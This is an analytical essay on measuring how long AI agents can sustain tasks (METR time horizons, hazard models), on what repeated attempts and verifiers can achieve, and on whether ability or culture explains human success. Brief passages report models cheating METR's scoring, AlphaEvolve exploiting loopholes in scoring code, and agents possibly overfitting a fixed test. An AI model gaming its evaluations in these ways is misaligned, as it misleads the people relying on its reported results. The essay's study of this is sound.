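METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, produces the most widely quoted figures on long tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR hires skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of the times in which they succeeded. Where it has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates. It then runs the model on each task, normally six times, inside a harness that provides tools. Reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated the scoring, and rescore them. Finally, METR fits a curve that relates success to the time *t* that a person needs:

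success rate = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β).

The 50% horizon is *h*, since the formula gives one half when *t* equals *h*. The exponent β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

A 16-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that the model works for 16 hours. METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they write in one go what people write in several drafts. The person in the comparison also takes longer than an employee who knows the project would, because they are closer to a new hire.

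METR counts a task as long only if nobody could easily split it up. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. This is a sensible way to exclude gains from running many copies of an AI. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure and found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. More recently, the doubling time has been closer to four months. The table gives METR's estimates on its first set of tasks and on the larger set it adopted in January 2026.

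| Model | Release | First task set | Larger task set |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 59 minutes | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 17 min | 3 h 34 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 h 49 min | 5 h 20 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | – | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | tested March 2026 | – | at least 16 hours |

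METR's estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose by more than half when METR changed its tasks and testing software. In March 2026, METR also corrected a curve-fitting mistake, lowering recent estimates by up to 20%. The figure for Opus 4.6 includes this correction, but those for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 do not.

The larger uncertainty comes from a shortage of long tasks. For Opus 4.5, METR's 95% interval on the first task set ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and METR doubted the upper end because it had too few long tasks to rule out high values. When it later tested Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The last row of the table is best read as a lower bound, because a model that completes nearly every task in the set might have a horizon of 20 hours or 200.

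Equal ratios on this scale may not represent equal progress either. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time people take. They found that difficulty for AI hardly changes across tasks that take people about 2 to 30 minutes, then rises again for longer ones. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

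In November 2026, METR published new evaluations in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises them from a report in *MIT Technology Review*. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models were weaker where the work called for judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Unlimited stamina would not obviously help with either task.

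The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally show far shorter horizons than METR's tests do. He also says that OpenAI's horizon for real work at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. But workplace tasks differ from METR's in more than length, because they depend on colleagues and unwritten knowledge and their results are harder to score. METR itself says that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work and that agents do worse on messier ones. Naam's evidence is a good reason not to use METR's horizons to predict what work an employee could hand over to an AI, but it doesn't show whether the models at these companies lost track of the task or lacked information.

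### Does a model have a half-life?

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, suggested that agents succeed less often at longer tasks because each agent has a constant chance of failing for every minute the task would take a person. Its success rate would then fall exponentially with task length, like radioactive decay, with the 50% horizon as the half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task would have a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

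This is the step-by-step arithmetic again, with minutes in place of steps, and it makes a testable prediction. The 80% horizon should be

ln(0.8) / ln(0.5) = 0.322

times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the horizons were 15 minutes and 59 minutes, a ratio of about 0.25. Ord reasonably considered that close enough, given the noise in the data.

Claude Opus 4.5 fits the theory much worse. The theory predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes from the model's 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, but METR estimated 27 minutes. The model completed some long tasks that it would have failed at a constant failure rate, but it was unreliable on much shorter ones.

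Part of the gap may be chance. If the true 50% horizon were at the bottom of METR's interval, the prediction would be 35 minutes, not far from the estimate. But the results for people in METR's data were also evidence against a constant rate. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant rate would predict about 6% success at 12 hours. Ord pointed out that their success rate at that length was still above 20%.

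Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a formula that lets the failure rate change during a task:

success rate = exp(−(*t*/*s*)^*k*),

where *s* sets the overall length scale. A *k* of 1 gives Ord's constant rate. If *k* is below 1, an agent that has survived the early part of a task becomes less likely to fail in each further minute. Hamilton found values of about 0.37 for people and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models, and no link between *k* and a model's size. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted this analysis and gave up the constant rate.

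A *k* of 0.6 lowers the predicted 80% horizon for Opus 4.5 from 93 minutes to about 44. To reach 27 minutes, *k* would have to be about 0.48, part of the way towards the human value. Ord had expected the model to have a more human-like *k* for this reason. He was puzzled when Hamilton's estimate was close to those for other models, and suspected noise. The choice of formula also matters a lot for dependable work. METR's curve and Hamilton's fit the data about equally well, but Ord notes that the 99% horizon is twenty times shorter on Hamilton's.

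Zhao (2026) shows in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that the curves don't support the conclusion that models make fewer mistakes as they work through a task, which would be the opposite of what Sinha and colleagues observed. The curves compare different tasks and never follow one task through time. Ord had raised the same possibility in a footnote to his first paper.

Suppose, for example, that an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on half of all tasks and 5 hours on the other half. It succeeds on 25% of one-hour tasks of the first kind and 87% of the second, or 56% overall. On two-hour tasks, its overall success rate is 41%, whereas a single constant failure rate would predict the square of 56%, or 31%. The failure rate is constant within every task, but it appears to decline with task length because a larger share of the successes on longer tasks comes from the easier kind.

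Zhao gets around this with repeated runs. If the failure rate is constant within each task, an agent is as likely to succeed in both of two runs at a one-hour task as in a single run at a two-hour task of the same kind. In the example, both happen 41% of the time. If agents succeed in both short runs more often than in the single long one, the failure rate must be rising within tasks. Zhao did not find clear evidence of a falling rate for any model in METR's data. For the five strongest models in the older data, the comparison pointed to a rising rate.

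These results depend on assumptions that the data can't confirm. One is that a two-hour task behaves like a one-hour task continued for another hour. In the newer data, the sign of a rising rate also disappeared when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on. The study is better evidence against models getting steadier than it is for models getting worse.

The mixture of tasks matters more for the overall argument than the exact shape of the curve. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, close to GPT-5's horizon, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If random slips caused all the failures, GPT-5 would have close to a 50% chance of success on each such task, and six runs would all have the same result only about 3% of the time. They had the same result on about two-thirds of the tasks. Many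 of the failures on long tasks must therefore come from something specific to the task that the model reliably can't handle.

This fits a rival to Ord's theory, from Hilton's *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, which treats the length of a task as a difficulty rating, like a chess opponent's rating, rather than as a chain of equally difficult steps. In the simplest version, the success rate is *h*/(*h* + *t*), where *h* is the 50% horizon and *t* is the length of the task, so the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. That matches Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost exactly, but it predicts an 80% horizon of 72 minutes for Opus 4.5, which is also far too long. A model that is very strong on some kinds of task and weak on others would have a flatter curve than either theory predicts. Such uneven ability, along with noise, is probably the most likely explanation for Opus 4.5's result.

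### Changing the time or the tools

*RE-Bench* (Wijk et al., METR, 2024) provided early evidence of how much AI agents and human experts benefit from extra time by testing both on the same seven research problems in machine learning. With a total of two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher than the best agents, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high.

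Wijk and colleagues reached 32 hours by combining separate attempts and counting the best, and no expert's attempt lasted longer than eight hours. The result shows that people gained more from additional time than the agents of 2024, which tended to run out of good ideas early. Current systems have horizons many times longer, so 32 hours should not be treated as their limit.

A more recent comparison used the same model with different tools. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to discover by acting, and people can solve all of them. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the foundation's standard harness. On the same day, it scored 99.9% in a second harness with features OpenAI designed to manage the text the model sees.

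The model's weights were the same in both cases, so it must have been able to do most of what it got wrong in the standard harness. This is a clear demonstration that a capable system can fail because of how it keeps track of its work. The lower score is still fairer for comparing Astra with other companies' models, and the foundation uses it that way. Astra may also have learned during training to work with its maker's own tools, in which case the second harness gave it a familiar way of working as well as a better memory.

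With tools and supervision, a model can carry out much longer tasks than it could alone. For example, AI agents under human supervision recently ported Bun, a program for running JavaScript, to the programming language Rust in 11 days. A port is unusually well suited to this approach because the old program defines what the new one should do, so neither the agents nor their supervisors have to keep deciding on the goal. Running the tests also shows where the two programs differ.

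Regular tests make a long task much easier to finish. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time would complete a 690-step task about once in a thousand tries. If a test after every 69 steps catches any error and sends it back to the start of that stretch, the system passes each stretch about half the time and needs about 1,380 steps in all. So the 11 days of the Bun port are weak evidence of how long a model can stay on course by itself, because the tests and the supervisors helped.

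### Is concentration separate from ability?

Sarah Constantin wrote *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences* (2019) after OpenAI published samples of text from its early model GPT-2. The samples read naturally to anyone who skimmed them for style and striking words. One resembled a science press release about the discovery of unicorns, and only a reader who was paying attention would notice that the animals had four horns. Constantin argued that people who aren't concentrating read, and often write, in much the same way, producing something that sounds right without checking whether it makes sense.

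Her observation supports distinguishing concentration from ability, since the same person can spot the four horns on one reading and miss them on the next. But her title makes the stronger claim that people use their general intelligence only while concentrating. On that view, people must concentrate to think well at all, even about a problem that takes two minutes.

Current models show something similar. A forum post, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, tested the model without written reasoning and put its 50% horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because Astra solved nearly all of the test. Mythos Preview, an earlier model, had a horizon of at least 16 hours on different tasks when it could reason and use tools. Written reasoning gives a model more steps of thought and a place to keep intermediate results, so the difference between these figures doesn't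 measure concentration alone.

Two results give the best evidence that a model's ability to stay on course can be separate from its ability to do hard steps. In the running-total experiment, models knew how to do every step and still failed. In the ARC-AGI-3 comparison, better handling of the record removed almost all of the failures. In both cases, the remedy did not change the hardest step the model could perform. A system of ordinary ability could therefore become much more useful on long tasks through better memory and tools, or through training that makes it less sensitive to its own past errors.

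But ability also affects concentration. Larger models lasted longer in the running-total experiment, even though it required no planning and the smaller models already did single steps almost perfectly. The link is probably closer on real tasks, because recovering from a mistake requires recognising it and often finding an approach that wasn't in the original plan. Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth of time horizons mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, together with better reasoning and tool use. Adapting to mistakes is the hardest of these to classify as intelligence or tirelessness, because it ranges from retrying a failed command, which takes hardly any intelligence, to realising on the third day that the whole design rests on a false assumption, which may take a great deal.

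Keeping an accurate record is therefore largely separate from general ability, but recovering from an unexpected error depends on it. How much each contributes to a given model's horizon remains unclear, because METR's tasks vary in difficulty and length at once. To help settle this, Zhao suggests testing a model repeatedly on longer and longer portions of the same task, and planting errors along the way to see whether it recovers.

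## What repeated attempts can reach without more ability

A system that can stay focused on a task for days can keep retrying after each failure. How much it achieves this way depends mainly on the chance that a single attempt succeeds and on whether anyone can recognise a success.

### The arithmetic of trying again

Suppose that each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability *p*, and that the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

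1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If each attempt has a chance *p* of succeeding, it takes roughly 3/*p* attempts to reach a 95% chance of at least one success. That is 300 attempts if *p* is 1% and three million if *p* is one in a million. At one in a million, 300 attempts give a 0.03% chance.

More attempts therefore help much only when *p* is not negligible. A person with time for 65 attempts at a problem with a *p* of 1% has a 48% chance of solving it. An equally able machine with 4.6 times the working hours can make 299 attempts, which raises the chance to 95%. On the one-in-a-million problem, neither has a realistic chance. Vinge's speeded-up dog is the extreme case, where *p* is zero and no number of attempts helps.

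The formula is usually too optimistic because attempts by the same model share its blind spots, so they are not independent. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, which varies their approach but doesn't supply an idea they lack. If a model has a 2% chance of solving each problem in half of a set and no chance on the rest, its average is 1%. From that average, the formula predicts that 300 attempts at each problem would solve 95% of the set, but the model would solve only about half.

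Repeated attempts succeed sooner when each one draws on what earlier attempts revealed. Consider a lock with three dials of ten digits each, which has 1,000 possible codes. Someone who guesses at random and keeps no record has a 63% chance of opening it within 1,000 guesses, while someone who crosses off each failed code is certain to open it by then. If each dial clicks at the right digit, 30 guesses are enough. Crossing off codes requires only a record of failures, but the clicks save far more work because they show which digits are right. Few research problems give such clear feedback on a failed attempt.

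### Why success needs a verifier

Many attempts produce many answers, and someone has to pick out the right one. If a verifier accepts every right answer and a fraction *f* of the wrong ones, the share of accepted answers that are right is

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

If 1% of attempts succeed and the verifier accepts 1% of wrong answers, only about half of the accepted answers are right. Making more attempts doesn't improve this share, since it adds right and wrong answers in the same proportion. If one attempt in a million succeeds and the verifier is the same, about one accepted answer in 10,000 is right. The verifier's error rate has to be well below the success rate, so harder problems need stricter verifiers.

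A second check with the same error rate would raise the share in the first case from 50% to 99% if the two checks made independent mistakes. But two reviewers may well overlook the same plausible error, and two copies of one model are even more likely to. Taking the most common answer works when the model is usually right. It fails on the problems where persistence matters most, because a right answer that turns up once in a hundred attempts probably won't be the most common one.

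### From repeated sampling to guided search

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (*Large Language Monkeys*, 2024) measured these effects by generating up to 10,000 answers to each problem, using models that are now far behind the best. On a set of real software faults with automatic tests, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250. If each attempt had a 15.9% chance of solving any given fault, 17 attempts would have solved about 95% of them. The faults that remained after 250 attempts must have been much harder for the model than the average.

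Differences between models were even larger on problems from programming competitions. Gemma 2B, a very small model, solved 0.02% of them with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. The older Pythia models solved none in 10,000 attempts. On mathematical word problems, Llama 3 models produced a right answer at least once for more than 95% of the problems. But choosing among the answers by majority vote or with a scoring model stopped improving after a few hundred attempts.

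Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a similar limit on FrontierMath, its set of hard mathematics problems with known answers. It counted a problem as solved if any of 127 runs of GPT-5 and other models of that generation had solved it. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reports a total of 165 of 290 problems, or 57%, and estimates that more runs of those models would not have raised it to 70%.

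AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, uses the scores of earlier attempts to guide later ones. A language model proposes changes to a program, and an automatic evaluator runs the new version and scores it. The best versions go into the prompts for the next round. AlphaEvolve found a procedure for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications. The previous best, based on a method from 1969, took 49.

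The AlphaEvolve team also tested what each part of the system contributed. Results got worse when the model had to start from the original program every time, and also when a smaller model proposed all the changes. Guided search therefore gained both from building on earlier attempts and from the model's ability.

The system can also exploit flaws in how it is scored. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems and found that it was good at locating loopholes in the scoring code. If the code tolerates small rounding errors, a long search may find an answer that passes only because of them. This is worse than a fixed error rate *f*, because the search moves towards the verifier's mistakes.

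Formal proof checkers are much harder to fool. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a computer can check every step of a proof. Tsoukalas and colleagues (2026) ran a proof-searching agent on 353 formal statements taken from open problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős, and it resolved nine. The statements varied widely in difficulty. Some were only variants or parts of a problem, so the nine included full and unambiguous solutions to four problems.

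### Sixty-eight open problems

In August 2026, Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose 68 open conjectures for a harder test. He picked those he thought most interesting and difficult, and included only problems whose solution by a human would merit a paper in a high-level journal. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, reports the results for five AI models.

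Each model had one attempt at each conjecture, and the attempt ended when the model had spent $300 or worked for 72 hours. It had programming tools, a place to keep notes and an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers, but no internet access or human help. To succeed, it had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean. A separate program confirmed that the proof was of exactly the right statement and added no new assumptions. Because of this check, a model could make any number of false starts without making the final result less reliable.

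A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none. Epoch then gave Astra further attempts, with larger budgets and various changes to the harness, which brought the total to five. All attempts cost more than $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the original test.

| Conjecture | Outcome | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
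|---|---|---:|---:|
| No. 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| No. 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| No. 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| No. 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| No. 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The first two rows are strong evidence of a difference in ability. Astra resolved these conjectures in all ten of its attempts, each time for less than $300. The other four models made eight attempts with the same $300 limit, and all failed. Eight failures would have been extremely unlikely if those models were as capable as Astra. Part of the difference could be in skill at writing Lean rather than at finding the argument, but Adamczewski and Bloom describe both arguments as elementary, so formalising them was probably not the main obstacle.

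Astra also reached the same result in different ways. Bloom's first impression was that the six disproofs of No. 74 contained three distinct arguments, as did the four proofs of No. 126. These conjectures were evidently well within Astra's ability, even though no mathematician had resolved them.

The other three rows show the value of effort. Every success on them cost more than $300, and most needed several attempts. No. 1, from 1931, is probably the oldest open problem Erdős posed. One of Astra's disproofs took 84 hours, longer than the original test allowed. Extra money and time turned a sizeable chance of success into actual success, as the formula predicts when *p* is about a third or a half.

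But the returns diminished quickly. The original test cost about $10,000 for each conjecture resolved, while the three additional conjectures cost roughly $67,000 each. Most of the extra money went on conjectures that Astra never resolved. It completed 172 attempts at 56 of these, between two and five for each.

These failures also show how strongly the attempts were correlated. Astra succeeded in 14 of its 192 attempts, or about 7%, on the 61 conjectures that it either resolved or tried repeatedly. If its chance of success had been about 7% on every conjecture, a run of 172 failures would happen about twice in a million. Some conjectures were within Astra's ability, and most were much harder.

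It is unclear how much further repeated attempts could reach. If *p* had been 1% for each of the 56 conjectures, Astra would still have had an 18% chance of failing all 172 times. At $300 an attempt, a success would then cost $30,000 on average, which a rich company might pay. If *p* were one in a million, a success would cost $300 million on average. 172 failures are too few to tell these cases apart.

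Later results suggest that a better model can resolve conjectures that Astra did not resolve with more attempts. By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had resolved 17 of the 68 conjectures, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the test's regularly updated results page. OpenAI resolved many of these at once with an unreleased model. Twelve of the 17 were not among Astra's five. Astra had failed at least twice on 56 of the 68 conjectures, which leaves only seven outside both groups, so at least five of the twelve must be among the 56. OpenAI may have spent much more on some of these solutions than Epoch did, so they don't isolate the effect of ability as the first two rows of the table do.

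Five conjectures are too few to measure how much effort can substitute for ability. Epoch gave extra attempts only to Astra, so nobody knows whether $200,000 of further attempts by GPT-5.5 would have produced any solutions. That experiment would test the question directly. The choice of conjectures also reflects one mathematician's taste, and the Lean requirement favours results with self-contained proofs. When an OpenAI model solved another Erdős problem earlier in 2026, its written proof took 18 pages. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) puts the later Lean version at 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof relied on a deep result that Lean's library did not yet contain. A model could have the right idea for such a problem and still exhaust its budget before finishing the formal proof.

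### Effort and ability in scored research

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports two results from AI research that look similar but support different conclusions. In both tasks, the AI could test its ideas against a score that people had fixed in advance.

In the first, a group of agents based on Anthropic's model Claude studied whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share they closed of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of this gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. They proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared their findings with one another.

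If the two researchers worked 40 hours each, the agents had ten times as many hours, so the comparison largely reflects effort. The agents' hours are cumulative, so they came from running copies as well as from running for a long time. The comparison may also reflect ability, but the published figures don't show how much of the gap the agents had closed after 80 hours, or how much the researchers would have closed after 800. Cost matters more to an employer than whether effort or ability produced the result, and $22.50 an hour is cheap for research that works.

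This research only partly worked. Anthropic says the result did not transfer cleanly to its full-sized models, as one would expect if some of the agents' gains came from fitting the particular test. People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, so the experiment provides little evidence about research judgement, the skill of choosing problems and experiments and interpreting their results.

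The second task is much better evidence of improvement in the models. Anthropic gives each new model the same code for training a small AI system and asks it to make the code as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

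Because the code and the checks stayed the same, most of the rise from 3 to 52 must come from the models, including how well they use repeated trials. Speed-ups multiply, so a model that finds successive 20% improvements needs about six to reach 3 times the original speed and about 22 to reach 52 times. Some of the later model's advantage may therefore come from continuing to find improvements after the easy ones run out. Anthropic doesn't say whether each model had the same number of trials, and separating the effect of better ideas from that of more ideas would require a fixed limit on trials. It also warns that the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code was, so 52 is not an estimate of how much faster real training has become.

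### Results that outrun the checking

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts that an unreleased model had largely written. The manuscripts fall into 372 families of related results, many of them on well-known open problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that a result took, on average, about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its premium service. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent.

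The collection is large because the model was given many different problems, rather than one problem to try thousands of times. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI gave it roughly 4,000 problems, which works out to about one published family for every 11. Attempts that take little computing help someone who will accept a solution to any of 4,000 problems much more than someone who needs a particular one solved. If the failures used as much computing as the successes, each family took closer to 32 hours than three when the failures are counted.

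The ratio is not a success rate, because OpenAI published only results that it considered significant, and some of those may be wrong. Suppose the model had found correct proofs for 400 of the problems and written convincing but false ones for the other 3,600. A check that accepted all the correct proofs and 2% of the false ones would let through 72 false proofs, so about 15% of the accepted results would be wrong.

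Lean can remove most of this uncertainty, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that only about 42% of the main results have a Lean formalisation. OpenAI acknowledged from the start that some of the others could contain errors.

The first errors came to light within a day of release. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes a wrong sign that invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction in two others that depended on it. OpenAI withdrew all three and revised 14 more. How errors spread matters for any estimate of reliability, because one mistake in a widely used result can invalidate several papers.

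Mathematicians had not reached a general verdict by late November. Infobae reports that Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly concerned about the proofs without a Lean version. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve, which would let outsiders see how often its attempts succeed.

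Even a successful Lean check can leave work for people to do. In September, OpenAI published a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, along with a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof doesn't match the argument in the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean version probably solves the problem, but a reader who wants to understand the solution can't assume that the computer has checked the written explanation.

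Experts have to read the manuscripts for the results without a Lean proof, and some are very hard to read. A mathematician quoted in ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) found the paper on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. Adamczewski and Bloom report that the organisers of the second round of First Proof, an earlier test of AI proofs, used 30 expert referees to judge 39 submissions, with two or three for each. At the same workload per referee, judging all 722 manuscripts would take about 555 experts.

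## What higher general ability adds

If each attempt at a problem has a one-in-a-million chance of success, a few hundred more attempts will barely help. A more able system has a better chance on each attempt, and on some problems a modest gain in ability helps more than any realistic amount of extra effort.

Suppose that solving a problem takes 12 choices in a row, with ten plausible options each time, and that the solver learns only at the end whether it chose well. A solver that can dismiss seven of the ten options at every step reduces the number of possible paths from 10^12 to 3^12, or about 531,000. Good judgement has cut the work by a factor of almost two million, while working around the clock gives a system only 4.6 times a person's hours. But the judgement has to be reliable. If the solver keeps the right option 95% of the time at each step, it has a 54% chance of keeping the right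 path. If it discards that path, no amount of searching among the others will help.

This advantage would nearly disappear if the solver got feedback on each choice, as with a combination lock whose dials click at the right digit. Higher ability therefore helps most when nobody can tell until late in the work whether it is going well.

### People and other animals

Bostrom compares the achievements of people with those of other apes to explain what better thinking could mean. In the passage that AI Impacts reprints, he writes that minor changes in brain volume and wiring can have major consequences. He expects larger consequences from machines because they allow much larger changes. A human brain is about three and a half times the size of a chimpanzee's. Size can't be the whole explanation, because a sperm whale's brain is about five times the size of a human one.

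Bostrom also suggests specific improvements, such as a larger working memory. People can hold only four or five items in mind at once, and a machine that could hold more might grasp relationships that people can only work through slowly. Effort can replace this ability in principle, but the time required soon becomes impractical as more facts have to be considered together. For example, 50 facts about a disease form 1,225 pairs, and a researcher who spent a minute on each could check them all in about 20 hours. If the answer depends on five facts together, there are about 2.1 million combinations, which would take four years of nonstop work. A mind that could consider all 50 facts at once might see the answer quickly.

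His other suggestion is special-purpose machinery. Seeing takes an enormous amount of computation, but it feels easy to people because part of the brain is dedicated to it. An AI with equally good machinery for engineering or business strategy might find those fields as easy as people find recognising faces.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute put more weight on breadth. In *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they point out that a peregrine falcon dives at 240 miles an hour and a sperm whale dives miles below the surface, but neither could do what the other does. People have built machines that go faster than the falcon and deeper than the whale, though their ancestors rarely had to build anything more complicated than a spear. They conclude that the best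 sign of generality is how much a mind can learn, rather than how much it already knows.

They compare two newcomers to a town. One memorises the route to each shop, while the other studies a map. The first may drive the familiar routes faster, but only the second can find a new address or avoid a traffic jam. A very patient driver without a map could eventually draw one by exploring every street, which is feasible in a town but not in a field with as many paths as the 12-step problem.

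*If Anyone Builds It* concedes that nobody has a mature formal theory of generality. Legg and Hutter's formula covers breadth but doesn't show how fast an agent learns. So although the comparison with animals shows that a large difference in ability can matter more than any amount of effort, it doesn't show how much an AI would gain from being somewhat more able than the best person.

### Culture and population

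The anthropologist Joseph Henrich explains human success differently in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). He argues that people dominate other species because they learn from one another and preserve what earlier generations discovered. European explorers stranded in the Arctic or the Australian desert often starved where local people lived well. The explorers were not stupid, but they couldn't work out in a few months what the locals had learned over many generations.

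Henrich had already given population size a definite role in a mathematical model from 2004. In each generation, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. A typical copy falls short by an amount α, but the copies vary, with a spread β, and occasionally somebody improves on the original. With *N* learners, average skill changes in each generation by

−α + β(0.577 + ln *N*).

Skill declines if the population is too small. The group needs about 620 people to maintain its skill when α is seven times β, and about 4,550 when α is nine times β. Henrich used the model to explain why Tasmanians apparently lost some of their tools after rising seas cut them off from Australia, although other researchers dispute that population size was the cause.

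Individual ability still matters in this model, because better learners lose less when they copy. If α fell from seven times β to three and a half times, a group of about 19 could maintain the same skill. Copies of an AI system could inherit everything in its weights without loss, so α would be close to zero. But identical copies may also vary little in what they produce, which would make β small, and if β were zero, no copy would improve on the original.

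Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, applies the cultural explanation to AI in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), an essay examining the argument that advanced AI threatens humanity's survival. She compares a Stone Age genius, who might struggle all day for a pot of water, with an ordinary American today, who can order drinks from across the ocean. The American's advantage comes from other people's discoveries and from trade, not from superior intelligence.

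If individual ability explains human success, a single AI system somewhat beyond the best people might pull far ahead of everyone. If accumulated culture explains it, that system would achieve roughly what one very gifted person could, and a large effect would require many systems that build on one another's results. Grace notes that about a hundred thousand people worked for several years on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb. The project took that long even though the mathematician John von Neumann, who had extraordinary ability, worked on it.

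Neither individual ability nor accumulated culture alone explains well what people can do. People had brains much like today's for perhaps 200,000 years before anyone farmed, so individual ability did not produce modern technology quickly. But chimpanzees raised in human homes have been surrounded by human culture and have learned very little of it. Ability seems to determine how much of a culture someone can absorb and add to, while what the culture has already accumulated determines most of what that person can then do.

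An AI system trained on human writing starts with much of that stock of knowledge. Grace guesses that AI systems will be better than people at extracting information from it and at coordinating, so the cultural explanation may not make them any less formidable. But some knowledge is harder to get from text. A factory's owner benefits from its designers' thinking, even if nobody wrote that thinking down.

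Grace also describes an exception. If the best mathematicians can only solve problems up to difficulty 9, humanity can't solve a problem of difficulty 10. The first AI that can would be only slightly better than the best mathematician, but it would solve a problem that all of humanity couldn't. So the value of a small gain in ability depends on whether many people's contributions add up or the most capable individual sets the limit.

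When a result depends on the best person working on a problem, adding people is a poor substitute for raising ability. If ability follows a bell curve, the best of 1,000 people is on average about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a million is about 4.9 above. Having a thousand times as many people therefore raises the best by only about 1.6 standard deviations, or 24 points on an IQ scale. Raising everyone in the original thousand by 24 points would have the same effect. Adding copies of one AI model helps even less, because they all start with the same ability.

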